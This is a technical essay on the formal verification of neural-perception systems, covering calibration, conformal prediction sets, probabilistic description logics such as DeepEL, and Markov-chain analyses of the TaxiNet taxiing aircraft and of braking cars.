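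A detector's scores can be calibrated overall but misleading for a particular class. Suppose a detector with the confusion matrix above attached the score 0.9896 to every label. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 98.96 per cent of its labels are right, but only 49 per cent of its person labels would be right. Engineers therefore need to check calibration separately for each reported class. Even then, calibrated scores for two labels do not determine how often both are right, so engineers still need the sum bound to combine them.

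Every figure so far also depends on the system being used in conditions like those in which engineers measured its errors. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. The busy shift was one example. Another is winter, when workers put on grey jackets and the share of people that the detector misclassifies as litter might rise from 5 to 20 per cent. The axioms would still be true and the proofs valid, but the uncertainties in the sum would be out of date. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another.

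The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, and successive video frames are not. At ten frames a second, a worker who crouches over a box for 30 seconds appears in 300 nearly identical frames. If the detector gets one right, it will probably get most of them right, so 300 correct readings are hardly more evidence than one. Suppose 3 million clean frames consist of 10,000 such episodes, and each episode provides only as much evidence as a single frame. The rule of three then has 10,000 trials to work with, and its bound is 3 in 10,000 per episode instead of one in a million per frame.

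The same dependence weakens a common safeguard. An engineer might have the vehicle drive over an object only after the classifier labels it as litter in three successive frames. If errors were independent and occurred in 5 per cent of frames, the classifier would mislabel a person in all three about once in 8,000 encounters. If the person's jacket causes the error, the error repeats in the second and third frames, and the rate stays close to 5 per cent.

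### Label sets with a measured error rate

Instead of attaching a number to one label, perception can report several labels and leave the choice open. Conformal prediction is a method that uses annotated data to construct such sets so that they contain the true value with a chosen probability, 1 − α. It works in four steps:

1. The engineers run the detector on N annotated objects. For each one they compute s, which is 1 minus the detector's score for the *true* label. A large s means that the detector did badly.
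2. They sort the N values from smallest to largest.
3. They take as threshold q the value in position k, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new object, the set contains every label whose score is at least 1 − q.

With N = 999 and α = 1 per cent, k is 990. Suppose the 990th value is 0.93. The set then includes every label with a score of at least 0.07. If the detector gives a crouching worker scores of 0.88 for litter and 0.10 for person, the set is {Person, Litter}. If it gives another object 0.98 for litter and 0.01 for person, the set is {Litter}.

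The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the annotated objects and the new one is equally likely. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) give the argument in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Under exchangeability, the new object's value of s is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label.

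This argument does not require calibrated scores. A detector with poor scores only produces larger sets. But the limits of testing still apply. If N is below 1/α − 1, the position k lies beyond the end of the list, and the only valid set contains every label. For an α of one in a million, the engineers need at least 999,999 annotated objects before the sets can exclude any label.

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift and for successive frames. A common workaround, which Geng and colleagues describe, is to treat each of T time steps separately and allow an error rate of α/T at each. This applies the sum bound to time steps instead of premises. For 300 frames and an overall error rate of 1 per cent, the rate allowed per frame is 1 in 30,000, so the prediction sets become very large. Verifying moving systems with conformal bounds therefore needs less conservative methods.

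### From label sets to actions

A reasoner can use label sets without any change to the logic. The software builds an ABox for each way of choosing one label from every set, then uses the reasoner to check whether the action is correct. It takes the action only if the check succeeds for every choice.

Suppose the sets for all the objects in a scene jointly contain the true labels with probability at least 1 − α, and the axioms and the other facts are true. When the sets contain all the true labels, one of the ABoxes is the true one. The reasoner has proved the action correct for that ABox, so by the soundness theorem the action is correct in the world. An action that is correct under every labelling in the sets can therefore be wrong only when some true label is missing from its set, which has probability at most α.

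For the set {Person, Litter}, the engineers first have to state which actions are acceptable. The vehicle may stop for anything, and it may drive only over things in DriveOver:

| Label chosen for o | May the vehicle stop? | May it drive over o? |
|---|---|---|
| Person | yes | no |
| Litter | yes | yes |

Stopping is acceptable in both rows, so the vehicle stops. If the set is {Litter}, only the second row remains and the vehicle may drive.

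This is the same reasoning by cases that led to SlowFor(o) when two cameras disagreed. The conclusion still depends on one of the labels being right, but a measurement now supports that assumption, which was unsupported in the camera example. The sets also identify which percepts are uncertain. The method of Qu and Veres needs this information in advance, because it has the robot test every truth value of each uncertain percept.

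Errors that the label sets do not cover must still be added to the sum. If α is 1 per cent, on(o,p) is wrong in another 1 per cent of cases and an axiom fails in 0.1 per cent, the vehicle acts wrongly in at most 2.1 per cent of cases. Missed persons need a separate term, because the detector constructs no label set for an object it has not detected. A scene with several objects also needs joint coverage. For 20 objects and an overall error of 1 per cent, the sum bound allows an error of 0.05 per cent per object, and calibrating to that level takes at least 1,999 annotated objects.

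### An average over cases

The probability 1 − α is an average over many cases, and the errors may fall anywhere among them. In the test set above, 1 per cent of the 10,000 objects are persons. If α is also 1 per cent, sets that omitted the label Person for every person could still meet the guarantee, as long as they were right about all the litter. The vehicle would then drive over every person even though coverage was 99 per cent.

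The remedy is to run the procedure on annotated persons alone and use the resulting threshold to decide whether "person" enters a set. The label then appears for at least 99 per cent of persons, however rare they are. However, more pieces of actual litter also receive the set {Person, Litter}, so the vehicle makes more unnecessary stops. Putting every label in every set would also be valid, but the vehicle would then never drive over anything, even litter.

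Even this guarantee is an average over persons. Suppose one person in ten is crouching, and the sets omit the label for 10 per cent of those who crouch and for nobody else. The overall omission rate is 1 per cent, which meets the guarantee, but the rate for a worker who crouches to pick up a box is 10 per cent. Geng and colleagues similarly observe that perception error varies with the situation, for example when speed blurs a camera image. They divide the possible situations into regions and compute a separate bound for each.

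Engineers can also calibrate separately for crouching workers, for poor light, or for crouching workers in poor light. Each group needs at least 99 annotated examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 1 per cent, and the software has to identify from its sensors which group applies. Engineers cannot divide the groups down to a single scene, because a particular worker in a particular posture and light occurs only once and has no error rate to measure.

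## Description logics that attach probabilities to perceived facts

A probabilistic description logic keeps the scores that thresholding discards. The perception software writes 0.7 :: Person(o) instead of Person(o), and the reasoner returns a probability for StopFor(o) instead of a yes or a no. A proof can then show that the reasoner computes this probability correctly from the scores and the axioms. Whether 70 per cent of the objects scored 0.7 are people still has to be measured.

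### Possible worlds

*Probabilistic Description Logics under the Distribution Semantics*, by Riguzzi, Bellodi and colleagues, presents DISPONTE, in which any axiom or fact may carry a probability p. The reasoner includes each such statement with probability p and leaves it out with probability 1 − p, independently of the others. Each combination of choices gives an ordinary knowledge base, called a possible world, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the worlds that entail it.

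Suppose two cameras report Person(o) with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. Three of the four worlds contain Person(o), and their probabilities sum to 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. Riguzzi and colleagues obtain the same figure for two sources that both identify an animal as a cat, and consider it reasonable if the sources are independent.

The result is higher than either score because o may still be a person in a world without the fact. A low score therefore never counts against a conclusion. In another of their examples, birds fly with probability 0.9, and adding 0.1 :: Flies(tweety) for the bird Tweety raises the probability that Tweety flies from 0.9 to 0.91. An engineer cannot express that o is probably not a person by giving Person(o) a score of 0.1.

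When an axiom has a probability, each world either includes the axiom for all objects or leaves it out. So 0.9 :: Litter ⊑ DriveOver expresses 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle may drive over every piece of litter. It does not mean that 90 per cent of the pieces are safe to drive over.

DISPONTE has no way to handle contradictions. If one camera reports Person(o) with probability 0.4 and the other reports Litter(o) with probability 0.7, the world with both facts has probability 0.28. That world is inconsistent and entails everything, so every statement gets a probability of at least 0.28, including the statement that the path is a person. Riguzzi and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from a knowledge base with inconsistent worlds.

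In *The Bayesian Ontology Language BEL*, Ceylan and Peñaloza drop the independence assumption instead. They label each axiom with a context, which is a combination of values for yes-or-no variables under which the axiom must hold. A Bayesian network, a graph of variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each, gives the joint probability of the contexts.

This can model a dirty lens. Suppose the lens is clean with probability 0.9, and the axioms ReportedPerson ⊑ Person and ReportedOnPath ⊑ OnPath both have the context "clean". The conclusion that the vehicle should stop for whatever the camera reports as a person on a path then has probability 0.9. DISPONTE would give 0.81 if each axiom had probability 0.9, because it treats the axioms as independent. But the language extends plain EL, which lacks ⊥, so no axiom can state that persons are not litter.

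### The neural ABox

DeepEL, the system that Longato and colleagues presented in 2026, allows such axioms and uses the contradictions they cause. Its knowledge base has a TBox, an ABox of certain facts, and a neural ABox for each object that a classifier has processed. If the classifier distinguishes the classes A₁ to Aₙ, the neural ABox for an object a is

{p₁ :: A₁(a), …, pₙ :: Aₙ(a)}

where pᵢ is the score for class Aᵢ. In the basic version the scores add up to 1, and each world contains exactly one of the n labels. The remaining probability of a label thus goes to rival labels, whereas in DISPONTE it goes to worlds that leave the matter open.

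When there are several objects or classifiers, a world ω consists of one label chosen from each neural ABox. Longato and colleagues assume for simplicity that the classifications are independent, so P(ω) is the product of the chosen labels' scores. Adding the TBox and the facts known with certainty to these labels gives an ordinary EL⊥ knowledge base, K(ω), which a reasoner can test for consistency.

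Let P(⊥) be the total probability of the worlds whose knowledge bases are inconsistent. DeepEL sets the probability of these worlds to zero and scales up the rest:

P′(ω) = P(ω) / (1 − P(⊥)) if K(ω) is consistent, and 0 otherwise.

The probability of a fact A(a) is the sum of P′(ω) over the worlds ω whose knowledge bases entail it. This sum is the probability of A(a) conditional on consistency.

### Two digits of equal parity

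Longato and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a classifier for handwritten digits. For an image α, it returns One with probability 0.35, Four with 0.20 and Seven with 0.45. Axioms such as Seven ⊑ Odd let the reasoner infer that α is odd with probability 0.80, although nobody trained the classifier on parity. Further axioms classify the digits 0 to 4 as small, so α is small with probability 0.55. It is both small and odd with probability 0.35, since only One has both properties. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.55 would give 0.44, which is wrong because the two properties depend on the same label.

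A second image, β, is an Eight with probability 0.6 and a Three with 0.4. A certain fact and two axioms state that α has the same parity as β. Without further axioms the reasoner accepts worlds in which α is both odd and even. It would then find α odd with probability 0.88 and even with 0.68. The axiom Even ⊓ Odd ⊑ ⊥ makes those worlds inconsistent:

| | One(α) | Four(α) | Seven(α) |
|---|---|---|---|
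| Eight(β) | 0.21, inconsistent | 0.12 | 0.27, inconsistent |
| Three(β) | 0.14 | 0.08, inconsistent | 0.18 |

The inconsistent worlds carry 0.21 + 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.56, so DeepEL divides the others by 0.44. The new probabilities are:

- α is odd: (0.14 + 0.18) / 0.44 = 0.73, down from 0.80.
- α is a small odd digit: 0.14 / 0.44 = 0.32, down from 0.35.
- β is a small odd digit: (0.14 + 0.18) / 0.44 = 0.73, up from 0.40.

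Longato and colleagues give 0.32 for β, the same value as for α. This is presumably a slip, because 0.32 is the sum for β before it is divided by 0.44. The correct value must equal the probability that α is odd, because Three is the only odd label β can have and the two digits are either both odd or both even in every remaining world.

### When conditioning moves belief away from the truth

Longato and colleagues describe the effect as a double-check, in which the system discards as erroneous perceptions that contradict its knowledge. But DeepEL discards combinations of labels, and it cannot identify which label in a combination was wrong.

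Suppose o is a worker in a thick insulating jacket. The ordinary camera gives probabilities of 0.7 for person and 0.3 for litter, and the thermal camera gives 0.1 and 0.9. The two consistent worlds have probabilities of 0.07 and 0.27, so after normalization the probability of Person(o) falls from 0.7 to 0.21. The axiom Person ⊓ Litter ⊑ ⊥ is correct, but enforcing it caused the thermal camera's error to outweigh the ordinary camera's more accurate reading.

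Shared errors do more harm. If a worker's grey jacket leads two cameras to each give a probability of 0.1 that the worker is a person, the second reading adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.1. DeepEL instead computes 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 0.012, which is about eight times too low.

DeepEL can go wrong even if both cameras have calibrated scores and their errors are independent. Let one object in a hundred be a person, and let both cameras give o a score of 0.3 for person. Persons start at odds of 1 to 99, and a score of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, so each camera has multiplied the odds by about 42. Two independent readings multiply them by 42 twice, to about 18 to 1. DeepEL multiplies 3/7 by 3/7 instead, which counts the rarity of persons twice. The same two scores therefore lead to very different answers:

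| How the two scores of 0.3 are combined | Probability that o is a person |
|---|---|
| DISPONTE | 0.51 |
| DeepEL | 0.16 |
| Bayes' rule with the base rate of 1 per cent | 0.95 |

DeepEL's calculation treats the true labels themselves as independent. It would be right for two separate objects, drawn independently, that later turned out to belong to the same class. But when two cameras look at one object, the two true labels must match from the start, so they can never be independent.

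A false axiom causes a different failure. The warehouse axiom Litter ⊓ Moving ⊑ ⊥ rules out moving litter, so it is false of a plastic bag in a draught. Suppose perception correctly favours litter (0.95) over person (0.05) and moving (0.9) over still (0.1). The true description, moving litter, starts with probability 0.855. DeepEL reduces this to zero and raises the probability that the bag is a person from 0.05 to 0.34. No further evidence about the bag can restore the true description, because it remains inconsistent with the axiom.

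### Translation into a logic program, and its cost

Longato and colleagues built their reasoner on Prolog instead of writing one from scratch. A tool called OWL2ASP turns the axioms into Prolog facts, so that Person ⊑ Protected becomes s0(person, protected). A fixed set of Prolog rules then reproduces the completion algorithm. To find out about o, the program answers the query d(o, stopfor).

The probabilities come from DeepProbLog, an extension of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities and a neural network can supply them. It calculates the probability of a query by adding up the probabilities of the worlds in which the query succeeds. Longato and colleagues point out that, because DeepProbLog treats separate probabilistic facts as independent, the program needs extra constraints to exclude worlds in which one object has two disjoint labels.

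The running time depends mainly on the number of worlds. Twenty objects with ten possible labels each produce 10²⁰ worlds, and the general algorithm tests them one by one. Each test takes polynomial time, but the total time is exponential, and Longato and colleagues state that no algorithm can improve on this bound in general. DeepProbLog often avoids listing the worlds by compiling the program into a compact formula, but the underlying problem remains PP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a logical formula true.

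### Scores that are not probabilities

The arithmetic so far requires scores that behave like probabilities. For other scores, Longato and colleagues replace multiplication and addition with ⊗ and ⊕, two operations that an engineer may choose. The operation ⊗ combines the scores of a world's labels into a confidence in that world, and ⊕ combines the confidences in the worlds that entail a conclusion into a confidence in that conclusion.

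One option is to use the minimum for ⊗ and the maximum for ⊕. A world then has the credibility of its least credible label, and a conclusion has that of the most credible world supporting it. For the two digits, "α is odd" gets 0.40 from the world with Seven and Three, and "α is even" gets 0.20 from the world with Four and Eight. With multiplication and the maximum, the values are 0.18 and 0.12. All these methods rank "odd" above "even", but none of the numbers is an error rate.

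Longato and colleagues acknowledge that no particular operation computes confidence correctly, because the term has no precise meaning. With the minimum and maximum, the result can at least be computed in polynomial time. An engineer who uses them still has to measure how often conclusions with a confidence of 0.40 are right.

### The experiment with animal images

Longato and colleagues tested a prototype on five tasks, one of which was separating carnivores from other animals. They used Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of 37,322 images of 50 kinds of mammal that lists 85 attributes, such as "swims" or "has hooves", for each kind. They used 80 per cent of the images for training and the rest for testing. Each attribute had its own small network, which received 2,048 numbers that a larger, already trained network had extracted from the image. Each attribute network was right on more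 than 95 per cent of the test images.

Axioms then derived broader classes. For example, an animal that lives on the ground and has four legs is terrestrial. The most complex of the five tasks used 19 axioms to sort animals into primates, aquatic animals, ungulates and others. In a second version, Longato and colleagues trained the attribute networks from scratch, with feedback only on whether the final conclusion was right.

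| Task | Accuracy, networks trained on attributes | Accuracy, networks trained on conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 99.08% | 99.05% |
| Aquatic | 98.98% | 99.08% |
| Ungulate | 97.75% | 97.96% |
| Combined | 97.62% | 97.83% |
| Carnivore | 96.80% | 96.73% |

These are good results for a prototype, and they show that the translation works on real images. The 96.8 per cent for carnivores was measured rather than proved, and it would change with different images. The split was by image rather than by species, so the test does not show how the system would perform on a kind of mammal outside the original fifty.

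The system also performed worse on some classes than it did overall. With networks trained on attributes, 11 per cent of the animals that the system classified as furry and aquatic did not belong in that class. For horned ungulates, the paper's text reports that training on conclusions raised recall from 94.3 to 96.5 per cent, but its tables show a fall from 98.4 to 96.1 per cent.

The experiment did not test most of what distinguishes DeepEL. None of the five TBoxes contains a disjointness axiom, and Longato and colleagues deliberately left one out of the terrestrial task. No world was therefore inconsistent, and the system never had to discard worlds or renormalise. They also report accuracy, precision and recall but not calibration, so the experiment does not show whether conclusions with a probability of 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time.

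Longato and colleagues traced typical errors back to perception. For example, the system often misclassified collies, which eat meat but do not hunt, in the carnivore task. Being able to locate mistakes this way helps people repair the system, which is an advantage over a single network that goes straight from image to category.

### The premises of "provably correct"

In *Introducing DeepEL (Extended Abstract)*, Longato, Huitzil and Peñaloza write that the logic allows "provably correct reasoning modulo a perception uncertainty". This is true in the narrow sense that, given the scores, the definitions fix one probability for each conclusion, and a correct reasoner computes it. The claim is too strong if "modulo" is taken to mean that the scores capture all the uncertainty.

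To get a guarantee about the warehouse, suppose that the axioms and the certain facts are true and that P′(ω) is the correct probability, given the images, that ω contains the true labels. By the soundness theorem, the conclusion is true whenever the world with the true labels entails it, so it is true with at least the probability that DeepEL computes.

The true probability of a statement may be higher than the one DeepEL gives, because some worlds entail neither the statement nor its opposite. Suppose a classifier gives an object o a score of 0.1 for person, 0.4 for litter and 0.5 for "unidentified obstacle", a class about which the TBox has no axioms. StopFor(o) then has probability 0.1 in DeepEL, but the true probability that the vehicle ought to stop could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. If a control program is designed to treat 0.1 as "90 per cent safe to proceed", it mistakenly counts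 an underived conclusion as false.

The assumption about P′(ω) requires, among other things, that the classifier is calibrated and that its list of labels includes the right one. A digit classifier shown the letter S will divide its probability among ten wrong answers. If the detector misses a person, that person has no neural ABox, so no world contains them.

Independence is the most disputed requirement. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues prove that a network becomes biased towards overconfidence when it is trained to satisfy logical constraints and its labels are treated as independent given the input. This could damage the calibration on which the probabilities depend in the version of DeepEL that learns from conclusions. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken and colleagues,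 2025) shows that such a model can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of labels. For example, an engineer may know that one of two objects is a person and the other is litter, but not which is which. No product of separate probabilities gives one half to each of these two cases and zero to the cases where both are people or both are litter.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) replies that independence is a modelling choice, and that DeepProbLog's rules can express dependent labels through shared causes. An engineer could add a probabilistic fact for a dirty lens and let both readings depend on it, much as in the Bayesian language of Ceylan and Peñaloza. This is a fair defence of DeepProbLog, but it doesn't apply to DeepEL as defined, which multiplies the scores. Even with the richer model, somebody has to measure how often the lens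 is dirty and how the readings fail when it is.

### When classifiers define the classes

The Hybrid Knowledge Bases in *Foundations of Formal Reasoning over Knowledge Bases Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Knowledge* (Cima, Console and Papi, 2026) combine a TBox with one yes-or-no classifier for every class and one for every relation. Each input is a list of values such as age or blood glucose, and the relation classifiers take pairs of inputs. In every model of the knowledge base, a class contains exactly the objects whose inputs its classifier accepts, so the classifier's output determines the fact instead of being evidence for it. Cima and colleagues call the classifiers "exact mappings" and assume that the TBox is free of errors.

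Contradictions can still arise. If the classifiers for "pregnant" and "male" both accept an input, and an axiom states that no pregnant patient is male, every model has to discard that input, which means treating it as a combination of values that no real patient has. Cima and colleagues consider only models that discard as little as possible, and prove that for finitely many inputs these models correspond to repairs.

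When inputs violate an axiom about a relation, there may be a choice of which input to discard. Suppose compatible blood donors must have compatible blood types, and the classifiers' outputs violate this rule for patients a and b. Discarding either patient's input removes the violation, so there are two minimal models. In *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information*, Papi adds a patient c who can donate to both. The skeptical semantics accepts what holds in every minimal model, so a query for possible donors returns c, who has one recipient left in each. A stricter semantics first removes every input that any minimal model discards. This removes both recipients, so the query no longer returns c.

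A reasoner for such a knowledge base can ask about all possible inputs, including those nobody has tested. This is expensive, since n yes-or-no attributes allow 2ⁿ inputs. Cima and colleagues worked out the complexity for a small description logic and simple neural networks, holding the axioms and the query fixed and counting only the size of the classifiers:

| Question | With axioms about relations | Without them |
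|---|---|---|
| Does any input survive? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this a skeptical answer? | coNExpTime-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this an answer under the stricter semantics? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

For the first question, an algorithm can guess one input and check that this input alone violates no axiom. A skeptical answer is harder to confirm because a counterexample is a whole model, which may be exponentially large. The class Σ₂ᵖ lies between the other two and corresponds to a guess followed by an NP-hard check. Papi reports early implementations. The implementation for axioms without relations could handle much larger datasets, and in preliminary tests it ran fastest with Marabou, a tool for verifying properties of neural networks. The classifiers still output only yes or no, and both papers leave probabilities to future work.

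Cima and colleagues illustrate this reasoning with a medical example in which each patient has five attributes with values from 0 to 2, and simple formulas serve as classifiers. The "pregnant" classifier accepts exactly the patients with a low body mass index, high blood glucose and a blood type other than O. The "male" classifier accepts those with a high body mass index, or a medium one and high haemoglobin. No input satisfies both, so the axiom that pregnant patients are not male holds for every input and the reasoner discards nothing.

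The formula for "diabetic" requires the index and the number of blood group antigens to add up to at least 3. A patient with a low index has 0 for the first and at most 2 for the second, so no pregnant patient is diabetic. This conclusion is true in every model of the knowledge base but false of real patients. Cima and colleagues chose the formulas only to illustrate their definitions, but the same reasoning would apply to a trained network. The proof is correct for the classes as the classifiers define them, but it doesn't support interpreting those classes as actual pregnancy and diabetes.

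If the litter classifier in the warehouse accepts an image of a crouching worker, the worker is litter by definition. If the person classifier also accepts the image, the knowledge base discards it as an input that no real object could produce, even though the worker is still on the path. The actual warehouse is a model of such a knowledge base only if the classifiers make no errors.

Engineers can avoid the confusion by naming the classes ReportedPerson and ReportedLitter. A proof that no image belongs to both classes then establishes a useful fact about the two networks, and it covers images outside any test set. It does not show how many people the networks report as litter.

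## Case studies that verify systems with measured perception errors

Whether the warehouse vehicle hits somebody depends on a whole run, in which it repeatedly perceives, acts and moves. Several research groups have built formal models of such runs, with measured error rates in place of the perception network. Instead of description logic, they use transition models, which list the situations a system can be in and the probability of moving from one to another.

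### A taxiing aircraft

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead.

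Nobody has a formal description of every image the camera might take, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They divide the aircraft's position into five ranges, from far left to far right, and its heading into three. For each true range, the table gives the probability of each estimate. They write the table as a map α from states to probability distributions over estimated states.

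The probabilities come from confusion matrices for 11,108 test images. This is the one for the heading, with each count also given as a share of its row:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

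TaxiNet identifies a straight heading correctly with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. Each row's counts are divided by that row's total, so these rates do not depend on how common each heading is in the test set.

Combining the table with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement gives a discrete-time Markov chain, a transition model in which the next state depends only on the current one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability of reaching an error state, which the model marks with −1. Păsăreanu and colleagues check two properties:

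- P=?[F(cte = −1)] is the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway, which means getting more than 8 metres from the centre line.
- P=?[F(he = −1)] is the probability that it eventually turns more than 35 degrees away from the line, from where it is hard to manoeuvre.

"Eventually" here means within a chosen number of steps.

### From misreadings to failures

The published model is small enough that the first few steering decisions can be worked out by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line with a straight heading. TaxiNet may misclassify the heading as left, and the controller then steers right to correct a nonexistent error. Over all combinations of readings, the aircraft steers right with probability 0.266 and left with probability 0.121.

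After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. The controller then steers left with probability 0.764, which corrects the mistake. With probability 0.037 it steers right again, and the aircraft exceeds the 35-degree limit. The probability of two right turns in a row is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent.

Continuing to the third decision gives the probabilities in the middle column below. The last column is for a version of the system with a run-time guard.

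| Failure within three steering decisions | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Aircraft turns more than 35 degrees | 1.71% | 0.76% |

These probabilities are low given that the network misreads a straight heading about one time in three. For three such readings, the sum bound only limits the probability of at least one error to 97.5 per cent. The Markov chain gives a far more useful answer because it includes later readings that undo earlier mistakes, but later readings cannot undo driving over a person.

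The model is coarse enough that a single turn moves the aircraft from one range of positions to the next, so the percentages do not estimate failure rates for a real aircraft. The model also treats each reading as an independent draw from the table, which can understate the risk if a shadow on the taxiway affects several images in a row.

### The run-time guard

The guard rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues built it by using decision-tree learning on a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of activity inside the network that occurred when its estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When an image matches one of the selected patterns, the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row.

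Of the 11,108 test images, 82.1 per cent pass the guard. Accuracy on these images is 76 per cent for heading and 66 per cent for position, compared with 70 and 62 per cent without the guard. When the model uses the confusion matrices for the passing images, the probability of each failure is less than half its original value. However, the guard lowers the probability that TaxiNet recognises a position right of the centre line from 0.658 to 0.628.

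In the model, ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This again assumes independent images. A lasting cause of rejections, such as low sun, would make the system abort much more often.

### What the confidence intervals add

The figure of 0.675 is estimated from 7,035 images, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.69. The estimates are less certain near the edge of the taxiway, where an error is most dangerous. The test set has only 398 images from the far left, and TaxiNet recognised that position in 25 per cent of them, with an interval of about 21 to 30 per cent.

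Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to account for this uncertainty. FACT takes the counts from the confusion matrices, derives a formula for the failure probability, and finds its smallest and largest values as the unknown rates vary within their confidence intervals. These values give a range for the failure probability at a chosen confidence level, here 95 to 99 per cent. The ranges were narrower with the guard than without it.

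PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30, but FACT could not get beyond a horizon of 4 (three steering decisions) within two hours. Reaching even that horizon required leaving out misclassifications that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 left headings as right, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.14 per cent. In the one case where Păsăreanu and colleagues could compare the results, including these misclassifications made very little difference.

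More images would narrow the intervals, but only for conditions like those in the test set. The guarantee assumes that the test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the aircraft will encounter the same distribution in use.

### Separate tables for light and dark

Splitting the TaxiNet images by brightness shows how much this assumption matters. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* reports that the network estimates heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. In the dark images where the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight, TaxiNet classified its heading as left 621 times and got both position and heading right only 499 times.

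The remedy is a separate table for each condition. A scenario consists of one condition and a fixed number of steps, here 20. Its summary is a matrix A with the probabilities of moving between safe states and a list b with the probability of failing from each state. Scenario 1 followed by scenario 2 has the summary (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

Suppose a system has two safe states, A and B. A scenario that starts in A ends in failure with probability 0.2, in A with probability 0.6 and in B with probability 0.2. A scenario that starts in B ends in failure with probability 0.1. The probability of failure over two consecutive runs starting in A is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

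For TaxiNet, the table below gives the worst-case probability of either kind of failure over 40 steps, if the aircraft starts on the line with a straight heading at least nine times in ten:

| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table mixes bright and dark images in the proportions of the test set. The 30.7 per cent risk calculated from it is ten times the risk of a bright run and little more than half the risk of a dark one, so a regulator who saw only that figure would not learn that the system is much safer by day.

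A proof rule can bound the probability of failure for every possible order of conditions. The engineer finds a constraint on the starting distribution such that every scenario fails with probability at most ε and the distribution of surviving runs still satisfies the constraint. The probability of a failure in any sequence of k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, the proof succeeds with ε = 0.306. The bound is therefore 52 per cent after two scenarios and 84 per cent after five, which is sound but of little practical use.

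For a simulated racing car that uses laser distance readings, the same method gave a worst-case failure probability of 34 per cent for four left turns and 7 per cent for four right turns. For any number of straight segments, the proof rule gave a bound of zero. That bound treats the measured frequencies as exact, so a misreading absent from the test data counts as impossible.

The guarantee now depends on experts listing all the relevant conditions and supplying representative data for each. The paper leaves gradual changes, such as the shift from bright to dark at dusk, to future work. It also advises taking its high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so abstract.

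### Detection rates that change with distance

Conditions can also vary within a single state of the model. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that brakes when its detector reports an obstacle. The detection rate changes continuously with distance, but a transition model has only a finite number of distance bins.

In one synthetic test, the detector reports an obstacle x metres away with probability 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). This probability falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. A model with a single bin for these distances uses the average, about 0.5. Collecting more data narrows the confidence interval around 0.5, but the model still overestimates the probability of detection at 40 metres.

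Cleaveland and colleagues therefore construct an interval Markov decision process, in which each probability is known only to lie in some interval and some choices remain open. They proceed in three steps:

1. They divide the distances into bins.
2. They compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole model with 20 bins, the sum bound requires 99.75 per cent confidence in each.
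3. They fit a smooth curve to all the data, estimate from it how much the rate changes within each bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends.

In the example, the third step widens the interval to roughly 0.26 to 0.74. PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision that the intervals and open choices allow.

The test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 and a parked red Toyota as the obstacle. To measure detection rates, the simulated car drove towards the obstacle 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 data points. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and had to brake to avoid the obstacle. It crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 62 to 70 per cent for the crash probability.

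The method's safety range was consistent with this result for every bin width tested, but without the third step it was consistent only for narrow bins. A model that used the measured frequencies alone, as in the PRISM analysis of TaxiNet, was wrong for every bin width. This is good evidence that the intervals are necessary. The experiment also shows that a guarantee can be correct even when the system is unsafe, since this car hits the obstacle about two times in three.

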